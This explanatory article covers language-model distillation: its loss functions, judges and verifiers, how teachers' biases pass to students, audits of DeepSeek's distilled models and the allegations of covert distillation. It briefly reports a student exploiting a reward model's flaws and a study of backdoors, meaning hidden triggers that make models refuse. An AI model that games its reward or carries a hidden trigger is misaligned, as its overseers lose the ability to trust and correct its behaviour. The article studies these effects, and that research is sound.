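# Where distillation gets its training signal, and the biases each source passes on

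## What distillation is and where its training targets come from

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on signals that another model or program produces. A model whose text or probabilities the student learns to match is called the teacher. The idea is older than language models. In 1996, Breiman and Shang trained a single decision tree to imitate an ensemble of trees, as Yamamoto and Wainwright recount in *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026). The usual aim was a smaller, cheaper model, but developers now use distillation more widely. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes Google's Gemma 3 learning from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 learning the skills of several specialist models, and Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 learning from a copy of itself with a hint in its prompt.

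A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts to make some tokens more likely and others less. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and models that descend from the same starting weights form a lineage. A rollout is a complete answer that the model writes during training, such as a worked solution to a maths problem.

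The training program adjusts the weights to push the student towards a target on a given input. The target can be a text, a probability distribution over tokens, or a higher score.

### Text from the teacher: off-policy distillation

In the simplest version the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts, and the student trains on those answers one token at a time. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ of length $L$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

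$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x).$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher, $p_S$ is the student, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This loss is the cross-entropy. The teacher's next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Most of the correction therefore goes to tokens the student did not expect. The name "off-policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever chooses the next action. It applies here because the text comes from a policy other than the student's.

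This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when a company sells access to a model but hides its probabilities. A developer who can see the probabilities can instead train the student on the teacher's full distribution at each position. Both versions train the student towards the same distribution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the cross-entropy equals the teacher's own entropy, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from teacher to student (defined below). The loss does not distinguish skills from habits, so with enough text the student moves towards everything in the teacher's distribution, including how often the teacher uses a stock phrase or refuses a request.

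The main weakness of off-policy training is exposure bias. The student trains only on openings that the teacher wrote, but later has to continue from its own. An early mistake puts it in a situation it hasn't trained on, where further mistakes are more likely. In imitation learning, which trains agents to copy an expert, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ per step can in the worst case accumulate a total error of order $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. Expert feedback on the situations the learner itself reaches can reduce this to order $\epsilon L$. The textbook offers these bounds only as an analogy, because language models do not satisfy the assumptions exactly. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

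### A grade for every token: on-policy distillation

The remedy is to let the student write the answer and have the teacher supply a target for every token of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, gave this a general form. At each position of the student's rollout, the teacher receives the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, and produces its own next-token distribution. The loss adds up the distances between the two models' distributions:

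$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The usual choice for $D$ is the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. In forward KL, $P$ is the teacher and $Q$ is the student; reverse KL swaps them. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and the unfinished sentence "The elephant is", the teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two synonyms and gives almost none to the third token.

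| | "big" | "large" | "purple" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Student A is closer to the teacher under forward KL, but Student B is closer under reverse KL. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so Student B's low probability for "large" adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.09), or 0.83, to its divergence. Student A's high probability for "purple" has little effect because the teacher gives the word a probability of only 0.01. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so "purple" adds 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01), or 1.02, to Student A's divergence, while Student B receives only a small penalty for underweighting the synonym "large".

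Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only at an exact match, so the direction matters when the student is too small to match the teacher or has not matched it yet. On student-written text, Agarwal and colleagues' basic version used forward KL and Thinking Machines used reverse KL, so the direction can be chosen separately from who writes the text. When Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward towards reverse KL, the students' output became less varied, and the best choice depended on the task. The example suggests that reverse KL can worsen inherited bias by strengthening a mild preference, since Student B writes "big" nine times in ten where the teacher is nearly indifferent.

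Reverse KL also makes it hard to teach a student something it would never write on its own. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with all other settings unchanged. On news facts the model did not already know, accuracy was 38.00% with forward KL and 11.00% with reverse KL. The gap was much narrower on tool use, where the model scored 34.02% before training, then 66.30% with forward KL and 55.67% with reverse KL.

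Many implementations skip the sum over the vocabulary and look only at the token that the student wrote. The textbook gives the resulting signal as

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A positive $A_t$ makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The signal is −3.4 if Student A writes "purple" and +0.36 if it writes "big". Calculating the signal takes little compute because the teacher only has to process the rollout once. However, Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a negative signal suppresses a token without identifying a better one.

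In an example of such grading from Thinking Machines, the question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer was zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen model, treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, solves the problem correctly. Its probabilities heavily penalised the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. The grade therefore measures agreement with the teacher at each step and tracks correctness only indirectly. In the same post, Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", meaning that a low value always corresponds to behaviour the teacher rates as probable. This is an advantage over many reward models, but where the teacher is consistently wrong, a low value means that the student is wrong in the same way.

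### A score for the whole answer: judges, verifiers and GRPO

A supervision source can also withhold both text and token probabilities and return only a score. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or ranks answers. A verifier is a checker that accepts or rejects an answer by comparing it with a reference, running tests or checking a proof. Reinforcement learning then turns the scores into changes to the weights, and a common method for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it. The student writes a group of $G$ answers to one question (16 in their case), each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

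$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose that a verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely by maximising

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\right],$$

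where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that wrote it. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. The last term, with strength $\beta$, holds the student near a reference copy $p_{\text{ref}}$.

Because of the advantage formula, a judge's errors affect the student only if they change the differences between scores within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all 16 answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. But dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference large. If 16 answers are equally good and a judge gives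 7.1 to the eight with bullet points and 7.0 to the rest, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if it had given 10 and 0.

The score is also sparse, because one number covers an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, while a teacher can grade each token. This difference affects how much compute training takes. Thinking Machines cites figures from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, who used 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning to reach 67.6% on a competition-maths benchmark, and 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation to reach 74.4%.

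### Several sources in one pipeline

Judges and verifiers can also filter text that a model has written. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes such a stage in the training of DeepSeek-R1. The developers had a checkpoint write answers to reasoning problems and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added roughly 200,000 samples on other subjects, some from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and some that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The student then trained on the combined set. The loss at this stage is ordinary cross-entropy and doesn't include the filter, but the filter's errors still affected which answers the student saw.

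The same model also learned from a judge. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, and its preferences became training data for a reward model, a network that scores answers. To limit the biases they expected from the judge, the developers asked for each comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, discarded pairs with a narrow margin, and kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the data. That left 66,000 pairs. They used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that longer training on them could lead the student to exploit the reward model's flaws. An odd habit in DeepSeek-R1 could therefore come from a checkpoint, an older model's prose, a judge or a verifier, and the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 could pick it up too.

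Authors disagree about whether learning from scores counts as distillation. In *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, Zhang (2026) treats token-level feedback from a teacher as the core of distillation, and GRPO with a verifier as a related but separate method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the word more loosely, to cover a stronger model supplying answers, preference data or verification for reinforcement learning. Zhang's definition is sensible for comparing loss functions, but the looser one works better for tracing bias, because a consistent preference in the scores can shape a student as surely as one in the text, and because pipelines like DeepSeek's use both.

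### Random and systematic error

Every supervision source makes mistakes, and it matters a lot whether those mistakes follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines this distinction formally for verifiers. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is correct. For example, a verifier might flip one verdict in five at random. An error is systematic if it depends on the question and the answer, as when a verifier accepts anything that contains a certain keyword. The rate of random error stays constant through training, but the rate of systematic error can rise or fall because the student can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

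When a student trains on more of a teacher's outputs, the teacher's random errors average out, but the student still learns its systematic errors. Suppose a teacher guesses the weight of parcels, and its guesses vary around the true weight with a standard deviation of 10 kg. A student that learns the average of 100 guesses about one parcel will typically be off by about 1 kg, and after 10,000 guesses by about 0.1 kg. If the teacher also adds 2 kg to every guess, the student will end up about 2 kg too high in both cases.

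Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a result of this kind for kernel regression, a classical method of fitting smooth functions. When the teacher has a fixed bias and the student's inputs follow a different distribution from the teacher's, a student that matches the teacher's outputs has an error that stays above a constant however large the sample. A student can still beat a model trained on the original data, because the teacher's averaging has already smoothed out some of the noise. As a remedy, Yamamoto and Wainwright have the teacher estimate the errors in the student's predictions instead, which brings the error down at the best achievable rate in the same setting. The theorem does not cover language models, though the mechanism is general.

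*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning, concludes that the damage from errors depends less on their rate than on whether the student can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, but under a fixed training budget they can also lower the final result. The evidence is narrow: 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

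The systematic errors to look for differ by source. Some entries below follow from how the signal works, while the risks for graded rollouts and for a teacher with extra information come from Zhang.

| Supervision source | Form of the signal | Bias to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger teacher, writing answers | Text | Style, stock phrases, confidence, refusal habits |
| Stronger teacher, grading rollouts | Token probabilities | Fluent but wrong guidance after a student's mistake |
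| Earlier checkpoint or specialist sibling | Text or token probabilities | Old habits that return along with the skill |
| The same model with privileged information (a solution, hint or rubric) | Token probabilities | Behaviour that makes sense only with the hint in view |
| LLM judge | Score or ranking | Taste for length, position or particular wording |
| Verifier | Accept or reject | Wrong answers that pass, right answers in an unexpected format that fail |

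### Evidence of inheritance

A teacher and a student can share a bias that the student did not get from the teacher. Both may have learned it from the same web text, or the student may have learned it from the prompts in its training set. Showing that a student inherited a bias from a source therefore requires three findings: the source has the bias, the student has it after training, and a student trained the same way with a different source has clearly less of it or none.

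*Imprinting* (2026) is a good example of how to collect all three. The researchers made two versions of one teacher, one more willing to accept harm in its decisions and one more inclined to avoid it. Both versions answered the same ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions, and the researchers trained students from several base models on one set of answers or the other. The students improved at the tasks, and their later decisions shifted towards their own teacher's disposition. The two sets differed only in which version had written them, so the questions cannot explain the difference between the students. Replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's made students more harm-avoiding, with no significant change in accuracy.

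A comparison student trained without the teacher matters most when the training data alone could produce the behaviour. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave in a set way (here, refuse) when a rare string appears in the prompt. The prompt positions where a student's trigger worked matched those in its training data, even when the teacher's trigger worked in more positions. Whether the student needed the teacher to learn the backdoor varied between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The paper therefore recommends comparing each student with its own teacher under several probes, and adding a student that trains without the teacher. For a judge or a verifier, the equivalent control is to swap the scorer and keep the prompts, starting weights and amount of training the same.

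Copied formatting can also be mistaken for a deeper similarity between student and teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared students of three teachers on the same base models and found that students tended to reproduce their own teacher's phrasing. Some teachers' outputs contain obvious markers, such as the tags that Qwen models put around their reasoning, so the researchers removed them and checked again. The students still used their teachers' characteristic phrasing in both maths answers and conversation.

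## Training on a frontier model's written answers

The most common form of distillation is off-policy distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a smaller model on text that a stronger model wrote. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT conversations, and the results looked very good. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such text. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

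The students did much worse on tests with known answers. On tasks that the imitation data barely covered, they closed little or none of the gap between ChatGPT and their base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy lists, which raters notice even if they don't check the facts. But Gudibande and colleagues found that a student could improve a lot on a narrow task if its training text focused on it. They also found that students wrote less toxic text when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does.

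### What DeepSeek-R1's students changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek got far better results from the same basic method. It fine-tuned six open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, most of them correct worked solutions. It did no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to Guo and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, it solved 47.0%. The smallest student solved 28.9%, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

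Several things had changed since 2023. The students now trained on long stretches of working before each answer, the developers had thrown out reasoning samples with wrong answers, and the newer base models had already learned a lot of mathematics. How much each change contributed is unclear. The result also fits the 2023 finding about narrow tasks, since reasoning problems made up most of the training text.

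The amount of text probably matters too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares two Qwen students with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from R1's written reasoning. DeepSeek's own student scored 82.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The other student, s1.1, had seen only about 1,000 worked solutions and scored 42.4%, below the 49.8% of an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model (one trained to follow requests) of the same size. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because DeepSeek's student started from a version of Qwen that specialises in maths.

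Factual knowledge still doesn't seem to transfer to the student. Kini and colleagues also asked questions about news from 2023, which fell within every model's training period. In their results, averaged by model, four of DeepSeek's students gave the right answer, alone or in a longer reply, 13.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the four corresponding instruction-tuned models.

### What the 2026 audits measured

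In that study, Kini and colleagues mainly examined side effects. They compared DeepSeek's students at 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. For toxicity, each model continued about 1,200 provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gudibande and colleagues had also used, and an automatic scorer rated the results. For stereotyping, the models had to agree or disagree with about 3,460 statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and an LLM judge marked the replies. For privacy, the prompt contained several people's personal details, followed by a request for one of those details.

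The published instruction-tuned average for toxicity includes a fifth model, Qwen3-4B, that has no distilled counterpart, and the one for stereotyping counts some models more than once. The third column of the table therefore repeats the comparison using individual results from only the four matching models. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned, as published | Instruction-tuned, matching four | Distilled |
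|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 17.72 | 20.01 | 20.28 |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 4.91 | 4.50 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyping, prompt that waives content rules | 1.82 | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| Refusal to give a verdict on simple moral questions | 0.52 | 0.65 | 32.00 |
| Refusal of questions about events after training | 24.52 | 26.74 | 8.15 |
| Private details leaked after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 27.95 | 5.12 |
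| Private details leaked after three examples of disclosing | 96.53 | 96.56 | 49.70 |

When matching models are compared, the average rise in toxicity almost disappears, but individual results vary widely. The 1.5B and 8B students scored more than 11 points higher than their counterparts, while the 7B student scored 16.9 points lower and the 14B student 5.0 points lower.

Stereotyping on neutral prompts rose, with nearly all of the increase coming from one model. The 1.5B student gave stereotyped replies 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its counterpart, while in the other three pairs the rate rose by at most one point. When the prompt told the models to ignore content rules, all four students did worse, by 1 to 19 points. When it also named a group to hate, the students did better on average, at 25.3% compared with 37.5% for their counterparts.

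Privacy improved by this measure, but some of the improvement may come from a lack of skill. After three examples of disclosing, the 1.5B student leaked details in 40% of its replies and explicitly refused in 7%, so more than half of the replies did neither. There is a similar doubt about the moral questions, where the s1.1 model of the same size "refused" every neutral question with no worked examples and none with five. A real reluctance to judge would be unlikely to disappear that way, so the score may partly measure trouble with the required format.

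The most solid change seems to be on questions about news from late 2025, which none of the models could have learned about in training. All four students declined these questions less often than their counterparts. Their rate of right answers stayed at about 15% (some of the answers were guessable), so wrong answers replaced the missing refusals. Kini and colleagues also report that the share of harmful requests that models handled safely fell from 80% to 20% after distillation. They do not break this figure down by model, so it is hard to tell whether one or two students account for the drop.

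Kini and colleagues did not run the tests on DeepSeek-R1 itself, so these results don't show that the students inherited anything from it. R1 may stereotype either more or less than Qwen's instruction-tuned models do.

The students also started from different models than the ones they were compared with. DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B students from the base versions of Qwen's maths models, and the 8B and 14B students from ordinary base models. None of these had the instruction tuning that the comparison models had. A student could therefore give more stereotyped replies because it lacked that tuning, whatever R1's habits were. Running the same tests on the base models would help separate the two explanations.

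In the audit, two 1.5B models, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, scored 23.59% and 23.85% for toxicity. Most of their rise over the instruction-tuned model probably came from their starting weights, though Kini and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning with GRPO. The developers of both models started from DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which already scored 23.29% before any of that reinforcement learning.

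The other comparison is between students of the same teacher. The s1.1 models and DeepSeek's students both learned from R1's text, but the s1.1 models refused 77% of the questions about late 2025, while DeepSeek's students refused 8%. The s1.1 models' toxicity was above 40% at every size tested. The students would not differ so much if the teacher alone determined these behaviours, so the choice and quantity of training text must matter a great deal, and so must the starting model.

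Kini and colleagues suggest that the side effects accompany general drift, which they measured as the KL divergence between each 1.5B model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. On the moral questions, the divergence was about 27 for DeepSeek's student and 410 for s1.1, which also had the worse refusal problem. They present this as a warning sign and make no causal claim. The divergence also grows with the length of the reply, so a model that writes long reasoning will show a large divergence even if its predictions for each token have shifted only slightly.

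### Repairing a student afterwards

A developer who finds such a problem in a released student often can't repeat the distillation, because the original training text is not public. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that doesn't need that text. The method uses pairs of answers, one desirable and one undesirable, to calculate which changes to the weights would favour the desirable answers. For the question of where fortune cookies originated, the desirable answer is San Francisco and the undesirable one is China.

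Making those changes directly could damage other abilities. The method therefore shrinks them in directions where a small change to the weights would strongly alter the student's predictions on ordinary text:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the gradient of a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer the desirable answers. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights in each direction. Shubham and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 samples of a public dataset, used in place of the missing one. The number $\beta$ sets the step size, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

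The experiment used six student models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from Qwen, the largest with 1.2 billion parameters. On held-out questions, the students' ethics scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% and their truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 6.1%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, got worse by at most 1.56%.

These repairs are small. The best truthfulness result for GPT-2 was a drop from 6.29 to 5.99 on a log-odds scale where lower is better. If a positive score means the model favours the false answer, as seems likely, the repaired model still favours it strongly.

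Shubham and colleagues also don't establish whether distillation caused the problem, because they give no scores for the two teachers or for the students before distillation. Their results show only that a developer can nudge a distilled model in a chosen direction. The GPT-2 students are also only partly comparable to models trained on a teacher's written answers, since they learned from a teacher's feedback on their own text.

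### Tracing mistakes to a particular teacher

The best evidence on inherited mistakes comes from particle physics. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists use small neural networks called taggers to pick out the jets that came from top quarks. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) paired each of six teachers with each of five kinds of student, for 30 pairs. They trained each student three times with each teacher and three times without a teacher, using the same distillation settings throughout. The right answer for every jet is known, so they could compare the teacher's and student's errors jet by jet.

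The students learned from the teacher's probabilities and also from the true labels. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.3\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_S) + 0.7 \cdot T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{(T)} \,\|\, p_S^{(T)}\big), \qquad T = 2,$$

where $y$ is the true label and CE is the cross-entropy. The superscript means that each model's raw score is divided by $T$ before it becomes a probability. This makes the probabilities less extreme, so that the student learns more from how sure the teacher was. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker gradients that result.

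Agarwal, Khare and Kumar set every tagger to accept half of the real top jets, then counted its false positives, the ordinary jets it accepted as top jets. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same student trained alone. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. This comparison, which the language-model audits lack, rules out the explanation that some jets are simply hard for every tagger.

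Inheriting the teacher's mistakes was nevertheless a small part of the total effect. The student called Transformer was tested on roughly 200,000 ordinary jets, both when trained alone and when distilled from the strongest teacher, a large pretrained tagger. Distillation cut the student's mistakes by 203, from 303 to 100, on jets that the teacher classified correctly, and raised them by 24, from 211 to 235, on jets that the teacher got wrong.

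The balance between mistakes removed and mistakes added depends on how good the teacher is. Averaged over the five students, the strongest teacher removed about 164 mistakes and added 21, a ratio of about eight to one, while the weakest removed 85 and added 43, or about two to one.

Distillation also hurt students on the top jets that the strongest teacher was least sure of. The teacher mistook about half of these for ordinary jets, and distillation pulled the students towards its errors. The smallest Transformer, with about 1,200 parameters, came no closer to its teacher's predictions and gained nothing from distillation. A student apparently needs some minimum capacity before it can copy its teacher's skill or mistakes.

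This result may not fully carry over to language models, partly because the students in the jet study also learned from true labels. Every student of the weakest teacher outperformed that teacher, and Agarwal, Khare and Kumar attribute this partly to the labels, which can correct the teacher's mistakes. Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT had no such labels. DeepSeek's filter for correct solutions does a similar job for mathematics, but it doesn't address stereotypes or errors about when to decline a question. In those areas, it is reasonable to expect students to remove fewer of the teacher's mistakes for each new one they add, though the jet study can't establish that.

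Filtering out stereotyped text would not block every bias either, because a student model can pick up some of its teacher's preferences from text that never mentions them.

### What happens to the teacher's uncertainty

A written answer also doesn't show how likely the teacher was to give a different one. Suppose a teacher would answer "yes" to a certain medical question six times in ten and "no" the other four. The training set usually contains one answer per question, say "yes", and a student that fits this example closely will answer "yes" every time. If the set contains hundreds of similar questions, both answers will appear in about the right proportion, and the student can learn the teacher's uncertainty from them. The student should therefore lose more of that uncertainty the more closely it fits each single example.

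Experimental evidence is mixed on whether distillation makes a student overconfident. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) used biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher and a smaller version, DistilGPT2, as the student. Ten students that learned from one sampled answer per question gave noticeably less varied answers than the teacher. In another experiment, 20 students that learned from an identical set of teacher answers gave slightly more varied answers than the teacher, a difference Cui and Pei call negligible. They don't explain why the results differ, and both models are tiny by current standards, so it is too early to say that distillation always makes a student overconfident.

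Asking the teacher more than once per question does seem to help. With five answers instead of one, the students' similarity to the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353. The match between the student's variability and the teacher's, measured by $R^2$ (where 1 would be perfect), rose from 0.071 to 0.138. The best results came from a method that also uses the student's own estimate and trusts whichever model varies less on the question. If $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the variances of the teacher's and student's answers, the teacher's weight is

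$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_S^2}.$$

This raised the two figures to 0.365 and 0.152. However, a model that Cui and Pei fine-tuned directly, without distillation, already had an $R^2$ of 0.151, so on that measure the extra answers mostly reversed the loss that training on single answers had caused.

Sampling more answers reduces only the random part of the teacher's error. A developer who samples a frontier model five times per prompt will get a more stable estimate of its typical answers, including the mistaken ones.

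Loss of uncertainty might also explain why DeepSeek's students stopped declining questions about recent news. Alternatively, R1 may rarely decline such questions, and the students may have copied that behavior. Measuring R1's refusal rate on the same questions would distinguish the two explanations.

### Covert distillation of commercial models

Many companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and some accuse rivals of doing it anyway. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic, which develops Claude, accused three Chinese companies of this. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made it a source of rewards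 for reinforcement learning. The US government made its own allegations in July and September.

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a student gained. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train R1's students. Anthropic also warned that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but its post includes no tests of the accused companies' models. Evidence from other students is mixed. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers, but the 2026 audit found a steep fall in safety among the students DeepSeek distilled from its own model.

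The most visible sign of copying is a model that gives its teacher's name as its own. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The name alone is limited evidence, because a model can pick it up from ChatGPT's answers on the web, which were common by then, without anyone having queried ChatGPT to train it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and say that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text from OpenAI in the last phase of that training.

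## A teacher that grades the student's own attempts: the geometry experiment

When a student trains on a teacher's written answers, the teacher only continues its own text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to respond to the student's text, including mistakes it would seldom make itself. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on one task where the teacher nearly always finishes its solutions and another where it often doesn't.

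The researchers used vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The student was a Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters, and the teacher had 8 billion. For off-policy distillation, the teacher wrote one solution per question, and the student trained on the solutions with the right final answer. For on-policy distillation, the loss was the reverse KL. The researchers trained four students per setting, with different random seeds, and tested each on 500 held-out questions. Each method had a fixed number of training steps, so using more questions did not lengthen training.

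### Good results on charts, poor results on geometry

On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher finishes 99% of its solutions and gets 84.4% of the questions right, while the student started at 66.8%. On-policy distillation with 300 questions raised the student to 82.6%, within 1.4 points of off-policy distillation with 3,000. The student seems to have first learned how to end a solution. Its disagreement with the teacher on the line that states the answer was above average during the first ten steps, but less than half the average by step 20.

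With 300 questions for both methods, on-policy distillation led by 2.7 points. But under the fixed schedule, the off-policy student trained on its 300 questions about 20 times, which was too many. A shorter schedule cut the lead to 1.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Geometry3K consists of problems with a diagram. The teacher finishes only 78% of its solutions within the limit of 1,536 tokens, and gets 57.0% of the problems right. Before training, the student finished 65% and got 36.6% right. The results after training, in percent, were:

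| Training problems | Right, off-policy | Right, on-policy | Finished, off-policy | Finished, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 78 | 64 |
| 300 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 73 | 62 |
| 900 | 48.1 | 40.2 | 76 | 63 |
| 2,101 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 76 | 64 |

At 900 problems, the on-policy students scored 7.9 points lower than the off-policy students. On average, 95 of the 500 test problems were finished only by the off-policy student, which added 8.8 points to the gap. Another 29 were finished only by the on-policy student, which reduced it by 2.2 points. Completion therefore accounts for 6.6 points of the gap, and most of the rest comes from problems that both students finished.

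Most of the on-policy students' unfinished answers ran well over the limit. When Yang and colleagues raised it to 4,096 tokens, the off-policy students' unfinished answers fell from 120 to 50 out of 500, but the on-policy students' fell only from 186 to 168.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that on-policy distillation "inherits the teacher" needs some qualification. The student left 35% of its solutions unfinished before training, and afterwards it still finished fewer than the teacher does when working alone. If it had copied the teacher's own habits, it would have improved. So the paper's explanation has to be about what the teacher does when it continues from the student's text.

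### Tests of the teacher's role

In the most convincing test, Yang and colleagues took the off-policy students, which had already learned to finish 76% of their test solutions, and gave them the usual 150 steps of on-policy distillation. Their rollouts ended less often, with most of the drop coming within 40 steps. By the end of training, they finished 62% of test solutions, and their accuracy had fallen by 5.9 points. On-policy training therefore made the students less likely to finish, although this test alone doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. On ChartQA, students that started the same way did about as well as those trained on-policy from the start.

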